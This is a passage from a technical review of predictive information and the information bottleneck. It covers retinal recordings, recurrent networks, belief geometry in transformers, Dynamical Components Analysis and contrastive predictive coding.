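They also point out that the solution is not unique, because overlapping directions that all have the same noise can give the same amounts of memory and prediction. If the resources a channel needs grow faster than the information it carries, as they might in a cell, spreading the information evenly across channels could take fewer resources than putting most of it in one.

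Statisticians have used the same directions since Harold Hotelling introduced *canonical correlation analysis* in 1935. It finds the combination of variables in one data set that correlates most strongly with a combination in another, then the next strongest pair, and so on. Here the two data sets are the past and the future. Canonical correlation analysis uses a significance test to choose how many pairs to keep, and weights each pair by its correlation. In the bottleneck, β sets both the number of directions and their precision. The bottleneck also treats past and future differently, because it compresses only the past.

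Under strong compression, a summary of the past usually keeps whatever changes slowly. *Information theory for dimensionality reduction in dynamical systems* (Schmitt, Koch-Janusz and colleagues, 2023) proves that for Markov dynamics the summary then depends on the pattern that fades most slowly. Creutzig and Sprekeler show that for Gaussian signals the solution resembles *slow feature analysis*, a method that looks for combinations of the input that vary as little as possible over time. The two methods can still rank signals differently. A series whose neighbouring values correlate at −0.9 tends to jump to the other side of its mean at each step, so slow feature analysis would rank it last. But as compression is relaxed, the information bottleneck starts storing it at the same point as a series with a correlation of 0.9, because the threshold 1/ρ² is the same for both.

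### Predicting a weight on a spring

Galstyan and colleagues apply their analysis to a weight that bounces on a spring under friction and random kicks. The weight's current position and velocity contain all the information its past provides about its future, so the problem is how best to store these two numbers to predict its motion a given time ahead.

The best single quantity to store is always a sum of position and velocity, with weights that depend on how far ahead the forecast looks. For a very short forecast the sum is nearly all position, but even the small share of velocity makes it considerably better than position alone. With light friction, position and velocity have equal weight at a quarter of the spring's period, and velocity has most of the weight at half a period. The second quantity to store is a difference of position and velocity. For very short forecasts it can supply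 a third as much predictive information as the sum, whatever the friction. At half a period, with light friction, the sum and the difference can supply equal amounts, so both are worth storing from the start.

This corrects the account in *Optimal prediction with resource constraints using the information bottleneck* (2021), which studied the same system but measured position and velocity on scales with unequal variances. The weights it found therefore did not directly show how much each variable mattered. It also dealt mainly with the best single quantity to store, so it offers little guidance on when a second is worth storing.

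### Building a smaller model of a linear system

Engineers face a version of this problem when they want a small model of a large machine. A *linear state-space model* describes a system with a list of hidden numbers, called its state. At each step, the new state is a fixed linear function of the old state and the input, and the output is a linear function of the state. The past can affect the future only through the state, so the state is a summary of the past in the sense of this section.

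In *Past-future information bottleneck in dynamical systems*, Creutzig, Globerson and Tishby (2009) compress the past of the input to predict the future of the output. For Gaussian inputs the calculation is of the same kind as before, and each direction that comes in as β rises adds one dimension to the state. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) describes the result as an optimal number of state variables for each β. Engineers usually estimate a model from data and then simplify it. The bottleneck does both at once, and *Past-future Information Bottleneck for linear feedback systems* uses it to produce a continuous range of reduced models.

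The calculation uses the system's *Hankel matrix*, a table of the effect of each past input on each future output. Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2022) write in *Understanding the Informational Structure of the Past-Future Bottleneck* that the bottleneck splits this table into independent parts and shrinks each one according to how much it helps prediction, until the weakest parts vanish. They warn that the shrunken table may not describe a real system.

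*Dynamics Aware Past-Future Information Bottleneck* (Chung and Tiomkin, 2026) shows that the standard solution to the past-future information bottleneck generally doesn't match any linear system, whatever its size. The solution is a table of how strongly each past input affects each future output. In a linear system with fixed rules, this effect depends only on the time between the two, so an input two steps before the present must affect the output three steps after it as much as an input four steps before affects the output one step after. The standard solution adjusts each entry of the table separately, which breaks this equality. Engineers then have to use the nearest table that does belong to a linear system, and they lose predictive information.

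Chung and Tiomkin avoid this by searching only among tables in which entries for times the same number of steps apart are equal. They tested the method on a simulation of two masses joined by springs, with a past and a future of seven steps each. The trade-off curve stayed very close to the unconstrained one, so the restriction loses little predictive information. The forecasts of the masses' movements were much more accurate. At β = 2.06 the typical error was 1.59, compared with 8.33 for the standard method after conversion to a real system, and at β = 2.40 it was 1.36 compared with 5.65. A controller designed with the new model worked nearly as well on the original masses as one designed with full knowledge of them.

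The evidence comes from one simulated system with five random input sequences, and it covers only β above 2 because the standard method became unstable below that. The theory requires as many inputs as outputs and does not extend to nonlinear systems. It guarantees that some linear system fits the compressed table, but doesn't limit that system's size. The original system has four state variables, and a system of that size with two inputs and two outputs has 16 adjustable numbers, whereas the search adjusts 52. A model that stores fewer bits about the past can therefore need more state variables than the system it is meant to simplify.

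## How close do networks and neurons come to the best trade-off?

The activity of a group of brain cells summarizes what the animal has sensed, and the hidden state of a neural network summarizes its input, so researchers can compare both with the trade-off curve. They estimate how many bits each summary carries about the past and about the future, and plot the two numbers as a point. The vertical distance from the point to the curve is the extra predictive information that the best summary of the same size would carry.

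This test requires a series whose best trade-off curve is known. *Predictive information in a sensory population* (Palmer, Marre and colleagues, 2013) used a bar that moves across a screen like the weight on a spring from the previous section. The bar's position and velocity are Gaussian, so the exact solution by Chechik and colleagues applies. The paper illustrates the limit with two observers who each have 0.42 bits of information about the bar's current motion. The one whose information is mostly about position has 0.40 bits about the motion a sixtieth of a second later, while the one whose information is mostly about velocity has only 0.18.

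### Cells in the retina

Palmer and colleagues recorded 53 ganglion cells in a salamander's retina. These cells carry the eye's output to the brain. In each sixtieth of a second, a cell almost always fires once or not at all, so the activity of a group of cells can be written as a short string of ones and zeros.

To measure how much information these strings carry about the future, they showed the retina the same future after many different pasts. They picked stretches of a simulated 10-million-step path that ended in the same two positions and joined them to a single continuation. This gave 30 futures, each with 100 different pasts. Shortly before the paths meet, the 100 trials for one future still show the retina different movements. If the responses differ systematically between futures at that point, they carry information about a movement that the retina has not yet seen. After the paths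 meet, the same calculation gives the information about the past.

One group of five cells carried 0.11 bits about the past. A summary with that much information about the past can hold at most 0.097 bits about the future. The cells reached 0.98 ± 0.39 of this bound, which is consistent with anything from about 60% of the bound to all of it.

According to the preprint, all 53 cells belonged to at least one group near the bound, but the abstract of the 2015 journal version of *Predictive information in a sensory population* gives "nearly every cell". Each cell belongs to 270,725 possible groups of five, so with errors this large, some groups could land near the bound by luck. Palmer and colleagues reply that a random group should not be expected to do well, because the brain selects which cells it reads together.

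Salisbury (2018), in *Is the Retina Optimized for Prediction?*, ran a harder test on randomly chosen groups from 48 rat cells. With the motion that Palmer and colleagues used, the groups fell well short of the bound. With slower motion, whose velocity stayed correlated for about 300 milliseconds instead of less than 100, most groups were just below it. The slower motion is closer to that of the animals, plants and water in the nature films that Salisbury analysed. In a later chapter, however, 1,000 random groups of five cells averaged only 52% of their bound in the moving-bar experiment.

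Salisbury suggests that salamanders may be tuned to faster motion than rats, although the two experiments also differed in brightness and in the colour of the bar. A simple filter can predict well here by adding the bar's recent velocity to its recent position. Like the rat cells, it reduces the response delay when the motion is slow.

The main weakness of both experiments is the small size of the groups. Palmer and colleagues could measure at most seven cells together, and Salisbury five, because the number of possible strings doubles with each cell. Such groups carry only a fraction of a bit, and there the curve nearly coincides with the diagonal, where every bit about the past is also a bit about the future. Cells can still fail the test in this range, as the rat cells did with fast motion. But the experiments don't show what happens at the bend of the curve, where more memory starts to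 add little information about the future.

Palmer and colleagues also asked whether a downstream cell could compress the signal again. They took groups of four ganglion cells, each group having 16 possible firing patterns, and tried all 65,536 rules for which patterns make the downstream cell fire. The best rule kept, on average, 82% of the information that the group's current pattern gave about its next one. A weighted sum with a threshold did nearly as well, so a real neuron could plausibly apply such a rule.

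Later, less direct tests also support the idea that early vision serves prediction. Wang, Segev and colleagues (2021), in *Maximally efficient prediction in the early fly visual system*, found near-optimal predictive information in a detailed simulation of a blowfly's motion-sensing cells during escape manoeuvres. They used a simulation because nobody can record from the whole network in a freely flying fly. Taylor, Zenke and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal prediction captures retinal spiking responses across animal species*, trained one model retina to predict natural movies about 100 milliseconds ahead and another to encode the present frame. The predictive model better matched recordings from several species, including primates, mice and salamanders. This favours prediction over plain compression as an account of the retina, but it does not measure how close the retina comes to the bound.

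### Recurrent networks on the same motion

In *On Predictive Information in RNNs*, Dong, Oktay and colleagues at Google (2019) tested artificial networks on the salamanders' task. They trained three kinds of recurrent network, which read a sequence one step at a time and carry a hidden state forward. The three were a plain recurrent network and two more elaborate types, the GRU and the LSTM, each with 32 hidden units. The networks trained on an unlimited supply of new sequences to predict the next position of the same simulated weight on a spring.

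A hidden state made of exact numbers can in theory store infinitely many bits about the past. To get a finite value, Dong and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every hidden unit, then varied the amount of noise to trace a curve for each network. Because they knew the noise distribution, they could put upper and lower bounds on the information about the past, using batches of 4,096 sequences. They estimated the information about the future with InfoNCE on the next 18 steps. They also applied the estimators to the exact best summaries, and the estimates matched the known values.

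Networks trained without noise fell clearly short of the best curve when the researchers added noise afterwards. Dong and colleagues plot this gap but do not give a single number for it. Networks trained with noise came close to the curve. At the same noise level, they held more information about both the past and the future than networks trained without it. The LSTM, the most complex of the three networks, used its memory less efficiently than the plain network. Training with InfoNCE instead of ordinary next-step prediction made little difference, which is unsurprising for a series whose next step depends only on the current position and velocity.

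Dong and colleagues conclude that ordinary training makes networks store details of the past that don't help with prediction. But the gap could also come from the noise added to measure the networks' information. Training without noise doesn't push a network to make its useful signals large, so a unit that varies little may hold a useful quantity, and equal noise on every unit destroys that quantity first. The result therefore depends partly on the noise the experimenters chose, whereas a ganglion cell is naturally noisy. The contrast they draw with "optimal" biological neurons is also weaker than it looks, because the evidence for the neurons comes from the corner of the plot where the optimal curve nearly matches the diagonal.

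They repeated the comparison on a collection of hand-drawn sheep, recorded as pen strokes. The best possible trade-off for these drawings is unknown, but the networks trained with noise again held more information about the future for the same memory. With only 100 training drawings, information about the future stopped growing at about 4 nats (5.8 bits) of memory, and a network with about that much memory drew the most convincing sheep. On another set of sketches, training with noise improved the networks' predictions for unseen drawings when there were 100 examples per category, but with 5,000 it mostly just reduced the memory they used.

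### Beliefs inside transformers

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models. Researchers who study transformers' internal summaries mostly examine whether these summaries represent what a perfect forecaster would need to know.

In a *hidden Markov process*, an unseen state can change at random from step to step and influences which symbol appears. The bag of two coins is a simple case where the hidden state is the chosen coin, which never changes. A forecaster needs only a *belief*, the probability of each hidden state given the symbols so far. After one head, the belief is 90% for the coin that favours heads, and after a head and a tail it returns to 50%. Two pasts that lead to the same belief give the same forecast, so they belong to the same causal state.

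In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer on Mess3, a process with three hidden states, each of which favours its own symbol and usually persists. A belief over the three states is a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal. A linear regression from the network's 64 activity values to the correct belief reproduced this fractal.

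Several controls support the result. The fractal emerged gradually during training, and it still appeared when the researchers fitted the regression to 20% of the sequences and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the sequences, every point collapsed to the centre of the triangle.

They also used the triples from the previous section, in which two coin flips are followed by a symbol that shows whether they differ. A perfect forecaster who starts without knowing the position in the triple passes through 36 different beliefs, many of which give the same forecast for the next symbol. The network still represented these beliefs differently. Distances between its internal representations matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95) much better than distances between the next-symbol forecasts (0.31). Training to predict the next symbol can produce these distinctions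 because one that is useless now may matter two symbols later. The regression worked only on the combined activity of all layers, so no single layer contained the whole belief.

We can't tell from these results where the transformer falls on the plot of past against future information. A regression that recovers the belief shows that the activity contains it, but the same activity could also contain every symbol the network has read. A transformer has little need to compress, since at each step it can use its activity from all earlier positions. Tracking beliefs exactly also wouldn't show that the network keeps little information about the past, because Mess3 has infinitely many beliefs. A perfect forecaster of an endless series would therefore need unlimited memory, and the best summary of limited size would lose the fractal's fine detail.

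Shai and colleagues didn't test how the network computes its beliefs, and their processes had only three to five hidden states. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out the computation for a transformer with one layer trained on Mess3. Exact updating goes one symbol at a time, and each step depends on the belief before it. Attention, the part of a transformer that gathers information from earlier positions, instead adds up a separate correction for each earlier symbol:

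$$\text{belief}\approx P(\text{state})+\sum_{s}\big[P(\text{state}\,|\,\text{symbol } s)-P(\text{state})\big]$$

The corrections shrink exponentially with distance. Their sum forms a different fractal, and the network's next stage turns it into the correct one.

*Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) extends the work to data generated by several hidden processes at once. The networks kept a separate belief for each process, even where this somewhat reduced accuracy. For three independent processes with three states each, separate beliefs take 6 numbers and a joint belief takes 26. This is the clearest sign of compression in these experiments, but using fewer dimensions doesn't necessarily mean storing fewer bits, because a single dimension can hold any number of them.

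### Beliefs that the network uses

A regression can also find information that the network never uses. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, tested this on Shai and colleagues' own Mess3 network. They changed the activity along the directions that the regression had found, so as to move the belief by a chosen amount, and checked whether the network's forecast changed as it should. They compared plain regression with a version that penalises large weights and with a direct search for directions that control the output:

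| Method | Error in reading the belief | Error in the forecast after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain regression | 0.00009 | 0.214 |
| Regression with a penalty | 0.0040 | 0.0020 |
| Direct search | 0.0032 | 0.0019 |

Plain regression read the beliefs most accurately, but changing the activity along its directions barely affected the forecast. This is because regression weights each direction by its covariance with the belief divided by the variance of the activity, so a direction in which the activity hardly varies can get a very large weight from a tiny correlation. The other two methods found directions that do control the forecast, so the network does use its beliefs, but reading the beliefs from those directions gives an error about 40 times larger than regression's. Some of the fine detail in the fractal may come from activity that has no effect on the output.

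*Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) reports that, in its easier test cases, an untrained transformer showed nearly the same transitions between states as a trained one. A network has therefore not necessarily learned the structure that can be read from its activity.

### From artificial sequences to text

Large language models also predict hidden Markov processes well. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave 12 existing models sequences from 75 such processes, without further training. As the context grew to 4,096 symbols, the predictions generally approached those of a forecaster who knows the process exactly. No single known algorithm matched the models in every case. Some of the relevant information could be read from early layers, but later layers did not use it.

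Ordinary text has no known hidden states, so *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) used generated text with a known hidden variable. A language model wrote ordinary text while a program nudged the model's internal activity in one of eight directions. The active direction changed about every 20 tokens, always to a neighbour on a ring. An ideal observer that knows exactly how each nudge changes the text can identify the active direction 76% of the time. Jerpelea trained a transformer with 110 million parameters on the text alone. A regression on its activity predicted the direction correctly 58% of the time and explained 49% of the variance in the ideal observer's beliefs.

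Another transformer, trained on text in which the direction jumped to any of the other seven, scored 52% and 41% on the same test. Most of the result therefore comes from recognising the eight directions, and a smaller part from learning which direction is likely to follow which.

The evidence is weakest for language models trained on natural text. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched the activity of a large pretrained model for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents, the shapes that beliefs over a few hidden states would form. Only one candidate both predicted the model's behaviour and affected it when the researchers altered the activity.

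## Can predictive information find a signal in noisy recordings?

A recording of a hundred neurons or thirty weather stations usually contains a lot of noise and a few patterns that unfold over time. Researchers often start by reducing the recording to a few outputs, each a weighted sum of the original channels. The standard method, *principal components analysis* (PCA), keeps the weighted sums that vary the most, which works only if the signal varies more than the noise.

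Suppose a recording has two channels. The first carries a signal with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 between neighbouring values, and the second is white noise with a variance of 10. PCA picks the noise because it has the larger variance. Neighbouring values of the signal share 1.20 bits of information if the signal is Gaussian, while those of the noise share none, so maximizing predictive information picks the signal. The maximum is sharp. A direction 10 degrees away from the signal has 0.46 bits, and an equal mix of the two channels, at 45 degrees to each, has a correlation of 0.08 and about 0.005 bits.

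The best direction isn't always the one where the signal is strongest. If the same noise enters both channels and the signal enters only the first, the difference between the channels contains the signal and no noise, so it has the signal's full 1.20 bits of predictive information. Its small variance doesn't reduce this, because rescaling a series doesn't change its predictive information.

### Dynamical Components Analysis

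Clark, Livezey and Bouchard (2019), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Temporal Structure in Noisy Data with Dynamical Components Analysis*, turned this idea into a method for any number of channels. Dynamical Components Analysis (DCA) takes a recording with n channels and looks for d outputs whose past and future, each T steps long, share the most information:

1. For every lag k from 0 to 2T − 1, compute the covariance of each channel with every channel k steps later. This gives 2T matrices C₀, C₁, …, each with n rows and n columns.
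2. Choose a projection matrix V with n rows and d columns, which turns each observation x into d outputs y = Vᵀx. The lagged covariances of the outputs are VᵀCₖV, so the recording itself is no longer needed.
3. Arrange these small matrices in a grid, with the covariance between steps i and j in row i and column j. Call the grid for T steps Σ_T and the grid for 2T steps Σ_2T.
4. Compute the predictive information from the two grids, as if the data were Gaussian.
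5. Adjust V to raise this value until it stops rising. Repeat from several random starting points, because the search can stop at a peak that is not the highest.

Step 4 uses the entropy of a Gaussian block. For T steps of d outputs it is ½ log₂[(2πe)^(dT) |Σ_T|], where |Σ_T| is the determinant of the grid, a single number that measures how widely the whole block spreads. In the formula 2S(T) − S(2T) the factors of 2πe cancel, which leaves

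$$I_{pred}(T,T)=\log_2|\Sigma_T|-\tfrac12\log_2|\Sigma_{2T}|$$

For the signal in the two-channel example with T = 1, the first determinant is 1 and the second is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so the formula gives 1.20 bits. Any reversible mixing of the d outputs leaves this value unchanged, so DCA finds a subspace, whereas PCA gives a ranked list of components.

Predictive information can depend enormously on the window length T. Clark and colleagues compare two Gaussian series whose correlations fade over about τ steps, one as e^(−k/τ) and the other as e^(−k²/τ²) at lag k. The first is a Markov process, and for τ = 10 it has 1.2 bits of predictive information at any window length. The second, which is much smoother, has 2.8 bits at T = 1 for the same τ, but about 0.15τ⁴ nats, or 2,200 bits, for long windows. That larger value assumes a noiseless recording. White noise with 1% of the series' variance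 cuts it to about 4 bits.

Long windows are expensive because the cost of the determinants grows as the cube of T. For a single output, there is a cheaper route through the power spectrum. Take the logarithm of the spectrum, split it into cosine waves, and let c_k be the coefficient of the kth wave. Li (2006), in *Some Notes on Mutual Information Between Past and Future*, gave several formulas for the information between an endless past and an endless future, and Proietti and Luati (2015), in *Generalised partial autocorrelations and the mutual information between past and future*, write the spectral one as

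$$I=\tfrac12\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}k\,c_k^2\ \text{nats}$$

In the process with a correlation of 0.9, c_k is 0.9^k/k. The sum is −ln 0.19 = 1.66, and half of it is 0.83 nats, or 1.20 bits. Clark and colleagues leave out the ½ in their main formula, which would give 2.40 bits, though they include it in an appendix calculation. The error doubles the value of every direction, so it doesn't change which direction scores highest. A greater drawback of the spectral version is that it finds outputs one at a time, removing each before it looks for the next, so it can miss pairs of outputs that predict each other.

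### Tests on hidden and real dynamics

Clark and colleagues first tested DCA on the *Lorenz system*, a set of three equations from a simplified model of fluid flow, whose solution loops chaotically around two lobes. They spread this three-dimensional path over 30 channels and added white noise that was much stronger in some directions than in others. The tenth-strongest noise direction had 8% of the variance of the strongest, and the twentieth had 0.4%, so a good projection could avoid most of the noise. DCA recovered the path at noise levels where PCA mostly returned noise.

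Meng, Luo and Bouchard (2022) ran a similar test in *Compressed Predictive Information Coding* and reported numerical results for DCA. DCA's three outputs explained 95% of the variance of the true path when the strongest noise direction had 17 times the variance of the strongest signal direction, but only 49% when that ratio was 28.

DCA uses only covariances, so it can miss structure in non-Gaussian data such as the Lorenz system. For example, it would find nothing in the chaotic but uncorrelated series x → 4x(1−x). Clark and colleagues therefore compared the Gaussian formula with a nearest-neighbour estimate, which does not assume Gaussian data. For single outputs computed from the clean Lorenz path, the two estimates tended to rise together, but sometimes one rose while the other fell. For single outputs from the 30 noisy channels, they agreed closely. With three outputs, each run of DCA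 raised both estimates. These results are encouraging, but the added noise was Gaussian, which favours the Gaussian formula, and the check covered only one artificial system with T = 1.

They then used four real recordings. For the two neural recordings, they predicted the animal's behaviour from three time steps of the reduced data. For the other two, they forecast the full data.

| Recording | Channels | Prediction compared with PCA | Rank correlations between the first three DCA and PCA components |
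|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey reaching for targets | 109 neurons | Better | 0.98, 0.76, 0.30 |
| Hippocampus of a rat chasing rewards | 55 neurons | Better | 0.42, 0.15, 0.12 |
| Daily temperatures in US cities | 30 cities | About the same | 1.00, 0.93, 0.78 |
| Human movement | 12 sensor readings | Better with few outputs | 0.89, 0.88, −0.11 |

The last column helps to explain the third. In the temperature data, the strongest variations are also the predictable ones, so the two methods find nearly the same components and DCA adds little. In the hippocampal data, the two methods find different components.

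DCA's advantage depends on what is being predicted. PCA was better at forecasting the activity of all the neurons a short time ahead, because it keeps the components that vary most, and these make up most of that activity. The Kalman filter, which fits an explicit model of hidden linear dynamics, beat DCA at decoding behaviour from the neurons but was generally worse at forecasting temperatures and movements. The filter has an advantage in this comparison because it uses every earlier observation, while each DCA output uses only the current one.

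DCA also can't distinguish a useful predictable signal from a useless one. Mains hum is one of the most predictable signals in an electrical recording, so an experimenter has to filter it out before running DCA.

Dynamical Component Analysis (DyCA) is a different method with almost the same name. It splits a recording into noise and a part that follows differential equations, without calculating mutual information. *Dimension reduction methods, persistent homology and machine learning for EEG signal analysis* (2025) applies it to the brain waves of people with epilepsy.

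### Slow features and processes that run one way

Slow feature analysis, an older method, looks for outputs that change slowly. It is based on the observation that objects rarely vanish from one moment to the next, while the raw signals that reach the eye change constantly. Each output must have a variance of 1 and be uncorrelated with the others, which rules out trivial answers such as a constant.

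If neighbouring values of an output have a correlation of ρ, the average squared change between them is 2 − 2ρ, so the slowest output has the highest correlation. For a Gaussian series, this output also has the most information between neighbouring values, as long as the correlations are positive. Slow feature analysis and DCA with T = 1 therefore agree on the best single output. They also agree on any number of outputs if the process is *reversible*, meaning that a recording played backwards has the same statistics.

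Slow feature analysis and DCA can disagree when the direction of time matters. Suppose two channels, A and B, trace a noisy circle, making a quarter turn at each step. The next value of B is 0.9 times the current value of A plus noise, and the next value of A is −0.9 times the current value of B plus noise. Played backwards, the pair would circle the other way. Neither channel is correlated with its own next value, so slow feature analysis treats both like white noise. If a third, independent channel has a correlation of 0.3 between neighbouring values, slow feature analysis picks it first, although it has only 0.07 bits of predictive information. With two outputs, DCA picks A and B, which together have 2.40 bits, because it takes into account how well each output predicts the other.

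DCA can also use longer windows, which is another advantage. Channel A has a correlation of −0.81 with its own value two steps later, so DCA with T = 2 can detect the circling from A alone. In the motor cortex recording, the best output for T = 20 had stronger oscillations than the best one for T = 1. DCA predicted better than slow feature analysis on all four real recordings, often by a wider margin as T increased.

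Creutzig and Sprekeler point out that slow feature analysis gives all its outputs the same amplitude, while the information bottleneck gives more to the more predictive ones. This matters in a sensory system with a limited number of neurons, which would do better to use more of them for the most predictive features.

### Predictive but not predictable

DCA applies the same weights to the past and the future. Tegmark (2019), in *Latent Representations of Dynamical Systems*, argues that this can waste information, because the features that help to predict the future are not always the features that can be predicted. He gives the example of a table with an orange on it and a pencil balanced on its tip. The orange is more useful for forecasting, because it will stay where it is, while the pencil will fall in an unknown direction. The pencil is more useful for reconstructing the past, because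 it was at least as well balanced a moment ago, while the orange could have rolled to its place from anywhere.

Using the same output for past and future can lose much of the predictive information. Suppose that channel A is independent noise at each step, and that each value of channel B is 0.9 times the previous value of A plus noise, with both channels scaled to a variance of 1. A helps predict B, but A can't be predicted and B predicts nothing. Keeping A from the past and B from the future captures all 1.20 bits of mutual information between neighbouring steps. The best single output for both, an equal mix of A and B, captures only 0.16 bits.

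Tegmark's own proof uses a milder case, in which separate summaries keep 0.29 bits and a shared one keeps 0.25. The two variables in the past have a correlation of one half and the two in the future are uncorrelated, so the past and future can't be neighbouring steps of a stationary series. Tegmark also simulated ten coupled oscillators with friction and random kicks, described by 20 numbers, and measured the information between states ten steps apart. Canonical correlation analysis, which gives the best pair of separate summaries, kept far more of this information than PCA and two other shared summaries.

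Clark and colleagues reply that this comparison left out the best shared summary. When they repeated the analysis with DCA on the oscillators and the noisy Lorenz data, a single projection kept nearly as much information as the separate ones. They accept that predictive and predictable features differ in general. Their reply answers Tegmark's oscillator result, but not the case of A and B, where one shared output loses 86% of the information.

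However, a shared projection never needs more than twice as many outputs as each separate one, because it can include both sets of features. In the example, DCA with two outputs keeps A and B and captures all 1.20 bits. Tegmark similarly notes that separate summaries could cut the number of outputs almost in half, and conjectures that a single summary is best only for reversible processes, which would exclude text, speech and music.

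### Replacing the projection with a network

A weighted sum can't undo a nonlinear distortion. In *Representation Learning for Sequence Data with Deep Autoencoding Predictive Components*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2020) passed the Lorenz path through a random neural network before adding noise. With noise as strong as the signal, DCA explained only 15% of the variance of the true path. Their method, *deep autoencoding predictive components*, replaces DCA's projection with a neural network that takes the whole sequence as input, then applies the same Gaussian formula to the network's outputs.

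A network with memory can raise this score without learning anything about the data. If it multiplies its last output by 0.9 and adds the new input, it turns white noise into the series with a correlation of 0.9. The outputs then have 1.20 bits of predictive information, although the input has none. DCA is safe from this because each of its outputs depends on only one observation. By the data processing inequality, the outputs can't then have more predictive information than the recording. (Creutzig and Sprekeler make a similar point about slow feature analysis, whose outputs depend only on the current input, so it can't make a signal slow by averaging it over time.)

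Bai and colleagues therefore add a second task, in which the network reconstructs randomly hidden parts of the input from its outputs. The table gives the share of variance explained (R²) with each objective alone and with both. In the Lorenz rows, R² measures recovery of the true path, and in the others it measures the accuracy of a linear forecast five steps ahead.

| Task | Predictive information only | Reconstruction only | Both |
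|---|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, noise as strong as the signal | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Lorenz, signal five times stronger | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| City temperatures | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Rat's position from hippocampus | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Monkey's movement from motor cortex | 0.24 | 0.35 | 0.52 |

Used alone, predictive information was the weaker objective in every row. It helped most when added to reconstruction on the neural recordings. The pattern was similar in speech recognition. A recogniser trained on 15 hours of transcribed speech had a word error rate of 8.98%. Pretraining on 81 hours of untranscribed speech gave 9.02% with predictive information alone, 8.15% with reconstruction alone and 7.74% with both. On a larger collection, the best version lowered the error rate from 5.11% to 4.70%. The wav2vec 2.0 system, which uses contrastive training (the kind behind InfoNCE), reached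 2.3% with about ten times as many parameters.

Meng and colleagues keep a linear projection, so that a neuroscientist can still see how much each neuron contributes to each output. Their *compressed predictive information coding* changes two other parts of DCA. It adds noise to the outputs, with a small network that sets the amount, and it replaces the Gaussian formula with bounds such as InfoNCE. The method minimises

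$$\beta\,I(\text{past input};\text{past output})-I(\text{past output};\text{future output})$$

This is a form of the information bottleneck that compresses the future as well as the past, with β setting the penalty on memory instead of the reward for prediction.

On the noisy Lorenz data, the new method still explained 92% of the variance when the strongest noise direction had 77 times the variance of the strongest signal direction, far beyond the point where DCA failed. Meng and colleagues write that at a ratio of about 130, the version with noisy outputs recovers the path and the version with noise-free outputs fails, but their table shows a higher R² for the noise-free version (0.91) than for the noisy one (0.60).

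The gains on neural recordings are small. For a forecast five steps ahead, the R² values were:

| Recording | DCA | New bounds, no added noise | New bounds and added noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor cortex | 0.251 | 0.265 | 0.268 |
| Hippocampus | 0.149 | 0.147 | 0.159 |

In motor cortex, most of the gain came from dropping the Gaussian formula. In the hippocampus, that change alone did not help, and the gain came from the added noise. Meng and colleagues chose the window length that worked best for the noisy version, which may explain part of its advantage.

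## Does maximising predictive information give networks useful representations?

Researchers also use prediction to train large networks on speech, images and video, where labelled examples are scarce but raw data are plentiful. They usually judge the learned representation by freezing the network and training a *linear classifier* on its outputs to identify the object in an image or the sound in a recording. This classifier can only compute weighted sums of the outputs. The representation counts as useful if the classifier does well.

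### Contrastive predictive coding

The best-known early method of this kind is *contrastive predictive coding* (CPC), which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. For speech, it works as follows:

1. An encoder turns every 10 milliseconds of the sound wave into a vector z.
2. A recurrent network reads these vectors in order and keeps a summary c of everything so far, which consists of 256 numbers.
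3. For each of the next 12 steps, a separate matrix W_k turns the summary into a guess at the vector k steps ahead. A candidate vector z gets the score exp(zᵀW_k c), which is high if it points in the guessed direction.
4. The true future vector competes with decoys, which are vectors from other moments in the same batch of recordings.
5. Training adjusts the encoder, the recurrent network and the matrices together to lower the InfoNCE loss.

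The network never has to reproduce the sound wave. Van den Oord and colleagues point out that an image can contain thousands of bits, while identifying which of 1,024 categories it belongs to takes only 10 bits, so a model that reproduces every detail uses most of its capacity on details irrelevant to the category.

Neighbouring stretches of sound are so alike that a network can recognise the next one by its similarity to the present one. To recognise a stretch further ahead, it must represent something that lasts longer, such as the speech sound in progress. A linear classifier identified 28.5% of speech sounds from the representations of a network trained to predict only 2 steps ahead, hardly better than with an untrained network. The figure was 64.6% with 12 steps and 63.8% with 16.

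The full comparison used 100 hours of English speech from 251 speakers:

| Input to the linear classifier | Speech sounds identified (41 kinds) | Speakers identified (251) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 27.6% | 1.9% |
| Standard hand-designed sound features | 39.7% | 17.6% |
| CPC | 64.6% | 97.4% |
| Same network trained on the labels | 74.6% | 98.5% |

A classifier with one hidden layer identified 72.5% of the speech sounds from the CPC representation, so the representation contained some information about the sounds that a linear classifier couldn't use.

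For images, van den Oord and colleagues divided each image into a 7 × 7 grid of overlapping patches and predicted the lower rows from the upper ones. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a linear classifier reached 48.7% accuracy, compared with 39.6% for the best earlier method that used the same type of network and no labels.

Later methods have surpassed these results. Newer image methods compared two altered copies of one picture instead of its upper and lower parts, and many then dropped the decoys. In 2025 one such method, LeJEPA, reached 79% on ImageNet, though with a much larger network. In speech, wav2vec 2.0 kept the contrastive test and outperformed CPC. CPC is now used mainly as an extra training signal, for example in *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), where the predictor also receives the agent's future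 actions.

### Which information does it maximise?

As the InfoNCE loss falls, a lower bound rises on the mutual information between the summary c and the future vector z. The network computes c from the past and z from the future, so by the data processing inequality

$$I(c_t;z_{t+k})\;\le\;I(\text{past};x_{t+k})\;\le\;I_{pred}$$

The predictive information of the data is therefore an upper limit that training approaches. CPC also raises a separate lower bound for each future step and never measures the information about all the steps together. The number of candidates in InfoNCE further limits each bound. A batch in the speech experiment held eight clips of 128 vectors each, so even if every vector served as a candidate, no bound could exceed 10 bits.

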